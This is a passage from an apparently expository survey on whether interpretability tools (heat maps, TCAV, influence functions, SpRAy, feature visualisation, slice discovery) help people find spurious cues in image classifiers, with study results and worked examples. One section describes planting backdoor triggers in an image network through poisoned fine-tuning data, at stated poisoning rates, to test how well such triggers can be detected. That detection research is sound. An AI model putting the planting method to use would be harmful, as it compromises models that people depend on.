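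Researchers tested heat maps on unfamiliar inputs by giving pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photos. They compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothes. For the plain gradient, the maps had similarity scores between 0.57 and 0.70, although their pixel rankings had almost nothing in common. A person looking at the map of a shoe might not notice that the network had never been trained on shoes.

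### People judge dog classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photos of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and a heat map for each photo. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The median ratings for three of the models were:

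| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were wrong. They also rejected the model with a re-initialised top layer and the one shown unfamiliar breeds, again because of their predictions.

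Spurious backgrounds were the exception, because participants did use the maps here. Most said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same as for the faultless model. Maps are most needed for this fault, because a model that relies on the background can make correct predictions until the background changes.

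Every participant saw both predictions and maps, so the study can't measure how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone. The task may also have encouraged participants to rely on the predictions, since many people can recognise a dog breed without help. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about. A researcher can also look at far more images than these participants did, and tools that group the maps from whole datasets are covered later.

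### A map designed to give the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether people would do better with better maps. They used an "oracle", an artificial map drawn by simple rules to help people answer the questions. They analysed results from 42 people with some machine learning experience, divided among seven groups of about six. One group saw no maps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle maps, either only while studying 32 examples or during the questions as well.

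Each person did two tasks. In model selection, they compared two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on images of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains. People mostly had to say which network was more likely to be right about an image. In counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether a network's answer would change if a large part of the image were blurred.

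For model selection, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always revealed the correct answer. For counterfactual simulation, the oracle map gave only a strong hint. It highlighted the vehicle if the network had detected one, and otherwise showed a random scatter to suggest that blurring would change nothing.

| Maps | When people saw them | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
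|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for the number of comparisons. The closest to significance was a 19-point drop in model selection for people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). With so few people per group, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Even people with the answer in front of them were right only about three-quarters of the time. Im and colleagues found that participants interpreted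 the oracle maps in very different ways.

In the study, only the oracle maps helped people describe the models, and only in model selection. In that task, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned how the networks differed on cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. In counterfactual simulation, people without maps gave the best descriptions, and 83.3% of them noticed that blurring never turned a "no" into a "yes", compared with 33.3% of those with oracle maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. The maps may have drawn attention away from this simple pattern in the predictions.

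### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work adds less evidence from users than one would expect from the number of participants. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 people, but it is probably the same research that Colin and colleagues reported in 2021, because the design matches, including the images of wolves and huskies. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps from differently trained networks gave enough information and made them trust the prediction. These ratings don't show whether the students could find a fault.

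A larger test, without users, suggests that the maps themselves add little. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one source and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the original hospital and at new sites in the USA and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest and used this measure to help predict which decisions were wrong. Adding it to the network's own confidence never improved the AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, the link between this measure and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, so an error detector adjusted at the first hospital became worse at the next.

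### What the scores cannot reveal

Some of these failures may have a mathematical cause. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who has two hypotheses about a model, for example that its output rises when a certain feature increases slightly, or that it falls. The user picks one by applying some rule to the feature's score. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right for any model that fits the first hypothesis, and the sensitivity the same for the second. The main theorem states that

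specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem requires four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
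- The baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave as either hypothesis says within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The proof for SHAP covers the usual method of filling in absent features.

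An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the feature is 0, the user wants to know how the model behaves between −1 and 1, and the baseline is the single value 2. By completeness, the score equals the output at 0 minus the output at 2. The five models below follow straight lines between the points shown.

| Behaviour near 0 | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Score |
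|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| Falling | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 5 |

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input.
2. Adjust the outputs further away until the score has whatever value you like. This leaves the behaviour near the input unchanged.
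3. Do this for a rising model and a falling one, and give them the same score.
4. A rule that sees only the score must treat both models alike. If it says "rising" with probability 0.7, it is right about the first model 70% of the time and about the second only 30%.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the other features' functions can't affect the score.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the networks people actually train may still be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether they could use a feature's score to predict if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem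 does not cover, were sometimes much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a map.

The theorem also leaves some questions that explanations can answer. For a linear model, the scores show how each feature affects the output. The plain gradient is reliable for a small enough change to one feature of a smooth model. Users can also change the input and run the model again. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a model is sensitive to a watermark of 10 pixels. If the limit on how fast the output can change is known, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A researcher who suspects a particular hospital tag could start by covering it on a few X-rays, but the blinded study in the next section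 tested people who had no such suspicion.

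## Finding a misleading cue that nobody has pointed out

In the wolf and husky experiment, the snow was noticeable in the photos themselves. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, examines a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and is not told that it relies on hospital tags.

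Real data can contain such cues. *ExSum* (2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which most of the COVID-19 X-rays came from a hospital specialising in pneumonia and had its name as a watermark. Most of the others came from elsewhere and had no watermark.

Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), includes the same experiments and describes two ways the engineer could proceed. She could list possible cues and test each one, which works only if the real cue is on her list and the tool doesn't wrongly flag the others. Or she could look at explanations of ordinary X-rays, which works only if a defective model's explanations look wrong even when the cue is absent.

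### Three planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They trained defective models by adding a cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They classed the blurred background as non-visible. In the hand X-rays, they added the cue to the pre-puberty class.

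To check that a model had learned to use the cue, they calculated a spurious score. If j is the class that had the cue in training, the score is

P(prediction with the cue = j | prediction without the cue ≠ j)

For example, if a model assigns 1,000 hand X-rays to other age groups, and pasting the tag onto them makes it label 900 of them pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model defective if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class. The experiments therefore compare clear-cut cases, and a "normal" model could still rely on a cue that nobody tested.

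Anyone who suspects a particular tag can calculate the score from the model's inputs and outputs alone, without an explanation tool. A tool therefore has to do more than confirm a cue that is easy to paste onto an image.

### TCAV: testing a concept the user names

Besides four kinds of heat map, the researchers tested two other types of explanation. One was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced to measure how much a concept such as "striped" affects a class such as "zebra". It works as follows:

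1. The user collects images that show the concept, and a set of random images. In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 images per concept were enough.
2. The tool runs the network on both sets and records the activations in one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
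4. For each image x in class k, it calculates how fast the network's score for the class, hₖ, rises as the activations f(x) move in that direction: S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photo is (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations towards "striped" makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra. If the gradient for another photo is (−1, 0.5), S is −0.2. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.9, regardless of how large each effect is.

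Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. The tool therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discards the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues call TCAV global because it describes a whole class instead of one image. But it can test only the concepts that the user thinks of. In one medical example, a network often overestimated the severity of mild diabetic eye disease. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of the next grade up was influencing its "mild" predictions, and a doctor wanted the network to give this sign less weight. The researchers already knew about the mistakes and used medical knowledge to choose which concepts to test.

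Heat maps do not always help, even when people are told which cues to consider. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photos with captions, then removed the captions to test whether the networks had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at heat maps for the same networks and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They reached the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

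### Influence functions: ranking the training examples

The other type of explanation traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the model's error on a test example would change if one training example were missing. The influence of training example z on test example t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

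L is the loss, which measures the error on one example. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z from the n training examples changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n.

Suppose a model has one parameter and always predicts the average of its 100 training values, which is 3, and its loss is half the squared error. For a training value of 6 and a test value of 5, the gradients are 3 − 6 = −3 and 3 − 5 = −2, and H is 1. The influence is −(−2 × −3) = −6, so removing the 6 should raise the test loss by 6/100, or 0.06. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.061.

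The formula assumes that training has found the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining for a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, but deep networks don't meet this assumption. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence using the linear model. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the influence rankings are for an imperfect approximation of the network.

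To find the hospital tag with influence functions, a researcher would have to pick a test X-ray with a tag and notice that the most influential training X-rays have one too. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) used the method to expose misleading cues in language data, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that those cues were known beforehand.

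### What the explanations reveal

Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures that compare explanations without involving people. For heat maps, each measure is a similarity score on which 1 means identical:

- The known-cue measure compares a defective model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. High scores are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a defective model and a normal one produce for an image without the cue. High scores are bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
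- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for an image with the cue. High scores are bad, because the normal model's map looks like the defective one's. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

For the hospital tag on the hand X-rays, the average scores were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
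| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The known-cue scores suggest that the maps mark the tag when a defective model uses it. For the blurred background, these scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps failed even when the user knew about the cue.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the two models. That difference may not help the engineer, who has no second model to compare with, and a different map needn't look wrong. It would also be useful to know how similar the maps are for two normal models trained from different random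 weights.

The last row of the table shows false alarms. A normal model almost never changes its answer to "pre-puberty" because of a tag, yet its maps resemble the ideal map of the tag almost as closely as a defective model's maps do. This may be because a gradient measures any response to a pixel, even one too weak to change the answer. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, also favour conspicuous marks whatever the model does with them. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault by itself, but it is a reason to calculate the spurious score.

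TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It distinguished defective models from normal ones when the researchers tested "tag" or "stripes" as a concept, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of model, so an engineer who tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist looks at would have seen no sign of the tag.

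Influence functions could make a defective model look better. One common check is whether the most influential training examples belong to the same class as the test example. For a tagged X-ray, more of these examples matched its class in the defective model, because every tagged training image was in the pre-puberty class.

A tool that proposes its own concepts might find a misleading cue that researchers don't already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts for TCAV. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

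### Two hundred people rate the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told some participants about possible spurious cues and left the others uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

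| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only participants who rejected the defective model were those who had been warned about the cues and had TCAV. This is the easiest case, since TCAV gives a score for a named concept and these participants knew which concepts to worry about. The warning didn't help participants who had no explanation, and they gave the defective model a higher median rating than the normal one.

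Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who hadn't heard about the cues. But these people did trust the defective model less when they had an explanation. Their median rating was 3, compared with 4 in the control group, a statistically significant difference for all three methods. With influential examples, the normal model's median rating was also 3, so people may have become more sceptical in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median rating stayed at 4, which suggests that the explanations conveyed something about the fault.

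A rating of 3 could lead a careful researcher to run more tests, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing the model. It also doesn't show that anyone had identified the cue. "Ineffective" is fair if the aim is to get people to reject the model, but too strong if the aim is to get them to examine it again.

The ratings may also understate what people noticed. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022) report that people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A later user study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), measured comprehension, perceived bias and trust separately, and found that people who better understood a biased model trusted it less.

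### Were these the right participants?

About half of the 200 participants had never trained a machine learning model. Thirty described themselves as researchers in the field and 21 as practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. The study is therefore weaker evidence about researchers than its repeated references to "practitioners" suggest. Even if all 51 researchers and practitioners had rejected the defective model, the overall median could still have been 3.

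Two findings give reason to doubt that experts would have done much better. The measures that involved no participants also gave little evidence that the tools reveal an unknown cue, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed most of the faults planted in their charts. However, an expert working on a real model could also examine its mistakes, edit images and look through the training data. The study tested whether explanations prompt suspicion, which is only the first step of such an investigation.

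In the thesis, Adebayo accepts another objection, that the inventors of many of these methods offered them as general aids to understanding rather than as tools for finding faults, but answers that people already use them to find faults. Adebayo also warns that the results may not carry over to other tasks or kinds of data. Guided backpropagation, for example, scored best on the known-cue measure despite its poor record when researchers randomise a network's weights.

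### A reply: the information is there, but people can't see it

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to the paper in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting first that its three measures are hard to interpret. In a toy test, the known-cue measure gave ideal heat maps a score of 1.000 and maps of pure noise 0.965, so it hardly distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found a similarity of almost zero between two images of random noise. The scaling of the pixel values may explain the conflict, but either way a score of 0.65 means little without a baseline from the same set-up.

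Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human user with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to distinguish defective networks from normal ones, using the explanations of 70 of each, and tested it on the remaining 60, where guessing would score 50%.

| Explanation | Accuracy, flat shapes | Accuracy, 3D shapes |
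|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Each range covers three cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate when given heat maps, even for images that had no cue and came from classes unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

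This is good evidence that explanations contain traces of a fault that people overlook. But it doesn't give the engineer a way to find an unknown cue, because the classifier was trained on dozens of models with the same cue as the ones in the test. Someone who could build that training set would already know what to look for. To find unknown cues, the classifier would have to detect models that rely on a cue absent from its training set.

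### Looking at the predictions instead

Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with a simple alternative, a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output. They invented two block-shaped animals, Peeky and Stretchy, that differ in the position of their legs. They then trained a network on images in which colour and block shape also gave hints about which animal was shown. Changing the legs' position flipped 41.7% of the network's predictions, while changing the colour flipped 7.1%.

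They then showed 240 people either the grid, automatically discovered concepts, or counterfactual images, which show how an animal would have to change for the network's answer to change. The participants judged which attributes affected the network's answers. Overall, the grid worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactual images, though the counterfactual images helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

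The task was easier than real discovery because the participants had a list of attributes to judge. Even so, the grid provides a baseline that an explanation tool has to beat. Sixt and colleagues also describe a real case in which Twitter users discovered, from outputs alone, that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour.

A more recent study suggests that misleading cues are still hard to find, even with software. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways to stop image classifiers from relying on such cues. All but one of the methods need labels that record which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, a tool that groups the heat maps of many images into clusters. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when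 very few images broke the link between the cue and the class.

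## Tools that search for faults across many examples

SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which Delzer and Bender had trouble with, looks for patterns in the heat maps of a whole dataset. A single heat map covers one image, and TCAV tests only the concepts a user names, so neither suits a researcher who doesn't know what is wrong. That researcher can try SpRAy, tools that generate images to activate part of a network, or tools that group a model's mistakes.

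### Clustering heat maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced SpRAy and tried it on two image classifiers: a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model built on statistics of small image patches. Both recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of labelled photos. They detected horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

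The researchers first looked at individual heat maps. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector maps highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, because they came from the same online photo collection. When the researchers removed the tag from a photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car, the classifier labelled the photo "horse".

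Looking through heat maps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. SpRAy shortens the work as follows:

1. It computes a heat map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to each input's contribution.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
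3. It links each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. It uses the links to estimate how many clusters there are and which maps belong to each.
5. A person looks at each cluster and works out what its images have in common.

For step 4, let W be the matrix of link strengths between maps, and let D be a diagonal matrix that contains the sum of each row of W. The tool calculates the eigenvalues of

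L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few weak links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. For example, if four maps form two pairs, each with a link of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters.

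For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy produced four clusters of horse photos. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two contained the tag, one in upright photos and the other in wide photos. Clustering the photos themselves did not isolate the tag, because it grouped them by scene and colour.

This only confirmed a fault that the researchers had already found by hand. Their other discovery is better evidence, because it was a fault that nobody had planted or suspected. To make photos square for the neural network, they had copied the pixels at the edges outwards, which gave many aeroplane photos a plain blue border. They had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem, but SpRAy revealed a small cluster of aeroplane photos whose maps highlighted the border. Replacing the border with random noise lowered the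 network's aeroplane score, and adding a sky-blue border to photos of other things raised it.

The last step depends heavily on human judgement. A person has to recognise what the images in a cluster share and know whether it is a legitimate cue, because the mathematics treats a cluster of tags the same way as a cluster of horses. People often have to find the clusters too. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports that Lapuschkin and colleagues read the cluster structure by hand. Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. Even then, they could not get a full set of usable labels for four of their nine datasets. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

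Their test was hard, since most of the datasets had only 1,000 images and the rarest groups had 10. Some of the results counted as failures may also have revealed other faults. In one set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Delzer and Bender describe the bar as a distraction from the cue they had planted, but a researcher looking for unknown faults would want to know about it.

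### Generating images that activate a network

Clustering can't reveal a cue that is missing from the user's images. Feature visualisation avoids this limit by creating an image from scratch. Let a(x) be the activation of a neuron, or the score for a class, when the network processes image x. The tool keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for the image

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) penalises unnatural patterns, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It usually starts from random pixels and repeatedly moves them a small step along the gradient.

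For example, a neuron with two pixel values between 0 and 1 as inputs might have the activation 3x₁ − 4x₂. Without the penalty, the gradient is (3, −4). The search starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the activation is −0.5. Adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.8, 0.1), where the activation is 2. The next step reaches the limits of the pixel values at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The finished image shows that the neuron responds to a bright first pixel next to a dark second one.

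In a deep network, the same search can produce what looks like noise. To get a recognisable image, tools shift or rotate it between steps, or use a second network to draw it. But a recognisable image can still misrepresent the network. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled normal photos. They also found that unaltered networks process feature visualisations very differently from real photos. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites an experiment in which visualisations gave people no better insight into a network than examples from the data did.

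### Twelve planted triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether generated images help people find faults. The researchers planted 12 trojans, which are learned links between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. They did this by fine-tuning the network on data in which a tiny share of the images (1 in 3,000 for each patch trigger, for example) had the trigger and a false label. The fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on normal photos by 2.9 percentage points.

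| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into a photo | A smiley face makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photo | The texture of elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that appears naturally | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers first tested 16 feature attribution methods from Captum, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They gave each method photos that already contained a patch and measured how closely its map matched the patch's position. Most methods had trouble beating an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures the change in the output, beat it consistently.

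The researchers then tested nine methods that generate or select images without access to the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, and one, TABOR, was designed to reconstruct planted triggers. The other four searched for patches that make the network misclassify a photo. One of these, SNAFUE, picks its patches from a library of real images.

Each method supplied ten images per trigger. Ten groups of 100 members of the public tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none was generally successful for style triggers. Feature visualisation of the class score was among the best methods, but visualising individual neurons inside the network worked less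 well. The group that saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin.

The task was easier than real fault-finding in two ways. Casper and colleagues ran the tools on the class with the fault, while a researcher who did not suspect a particular class would have 1,000 to check. People also chose from eight options, and recognising a fork in a list is easier than naming one from a distorted picture. Casper and colleagues conclude that image generation achieves more than feature attribution while using less information, but they never showed the attribution maps to people, so the two kinds of tool were not tested in the same way.

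SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. Patches showing cats made a smaller network classify photos of envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. SNAFUE was much less successful when the classes were unrelated. Of 1,000 patches meant to get clothing classified as traffic objects, only one worked on at least half the photos.

### The 2024 competition

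The same benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants had to beat the earlier best score of 49% on the public test. They could also try to identify, by any means, four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | How it looked for a trigger | Secret triggers found |
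|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trained an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranked words by how strongly they affect the class | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructed a patch, described it in words and redrew it | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Used feature visualisation with a reward for variety | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Searched for patches among real images | 1 of 4 |

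RFLA-Gen2 set a record on the public test. TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept, so a user can test thousands of words without collecting example images.

Both entries that found every secret trigger compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs listed the words that affected the faulty network more than they affected an ordinary network trained on the same kind of photos. Having a clean network for comparison is a considerable advantage. A researcher who has fine-tuned a public model can use the original, but someone who trained a model from scratch usually has no clean copy. The entrants were also specialists, so their guesses show what the methods can reveal when experts use them. Styles remained difficult to find even after the competition.

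### Grouping a model's mistakes

Slice discovery starts from the errors instead of the network's internals. A slice is a set of inputs with something in common, such as photos of stop signs in snow. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an attribute as a source of error if

e(S with the attribute) ≫ e(S without it)

where e is the error rate and both sets contain images of the same class. A typical tool runs the model on labelled images and converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It then clusters the images using both these numbers and the model's errors. The user looks at the clusters with many errors and guesses what they have in common.

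Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these guesses are right. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photos and planted no faults. Two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 20 slices each. For comparison, the researchers made 20 "slices" by picking the network's mistakes at random. Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience looked at 12 slices each, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw up to 20 photos and described a group on which they thought the network did badly.

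The researchers then found other photos that fitted each description and ran the network on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole.

| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
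| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. Its 38-point uplift is strong evidence for a study of this size, because the faults were natural and the comparison group also had examples of errors to look at. But the study had only 15 participants. The researchers also left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found too few matching photos, so the results may not apply to rare groups. Even looking at random mistakes was fairly useful, since about a third of the resulting hypotheses were correct.

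A convincing slice can still be misleading. The number of photos that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct. Suppose a network detects 70% of trains, whether or not there is snow. It will miss 60 trains in 200 snowy photos, and a tool that looks for errors may show the user 18 of those misses and two successes. The network's accuracy on these 20 photos is 10%, even though snow has no effect on it. Users can avoid wrongly blaming snow by testing the network on a fresh sample of snowy photos.

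People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of them, all three descriptions were different. One slice they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

Newer tools automate more of the describing and checking. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), early methods often produced slices without a clear theme, and later ones label images with tags before grouping them. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model helps propose possible faults, which the tool then tests statistically. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) applies slice discovery to text. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures whether the images in a slice come from the same known group of errors. This is a useful check on the grouping, but it doesn't show whether a person would describe the fault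 correctly.

### What the user needs to start with

None of these tools requires the user to name the fault, but each requires something else:

| Tool | What the user must have | What the user must suspect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering heat maps | Many images, some of which contain the cue | Nothing | Complex cues, or cues in very few images |
| Generating images | Access to the network's internals | Which class or neuron to examine | Styles and textures |
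| Slice discovery | Correctly labelled images, including some the model gets wrong | Nothing | Cues that cause no errors in those images |

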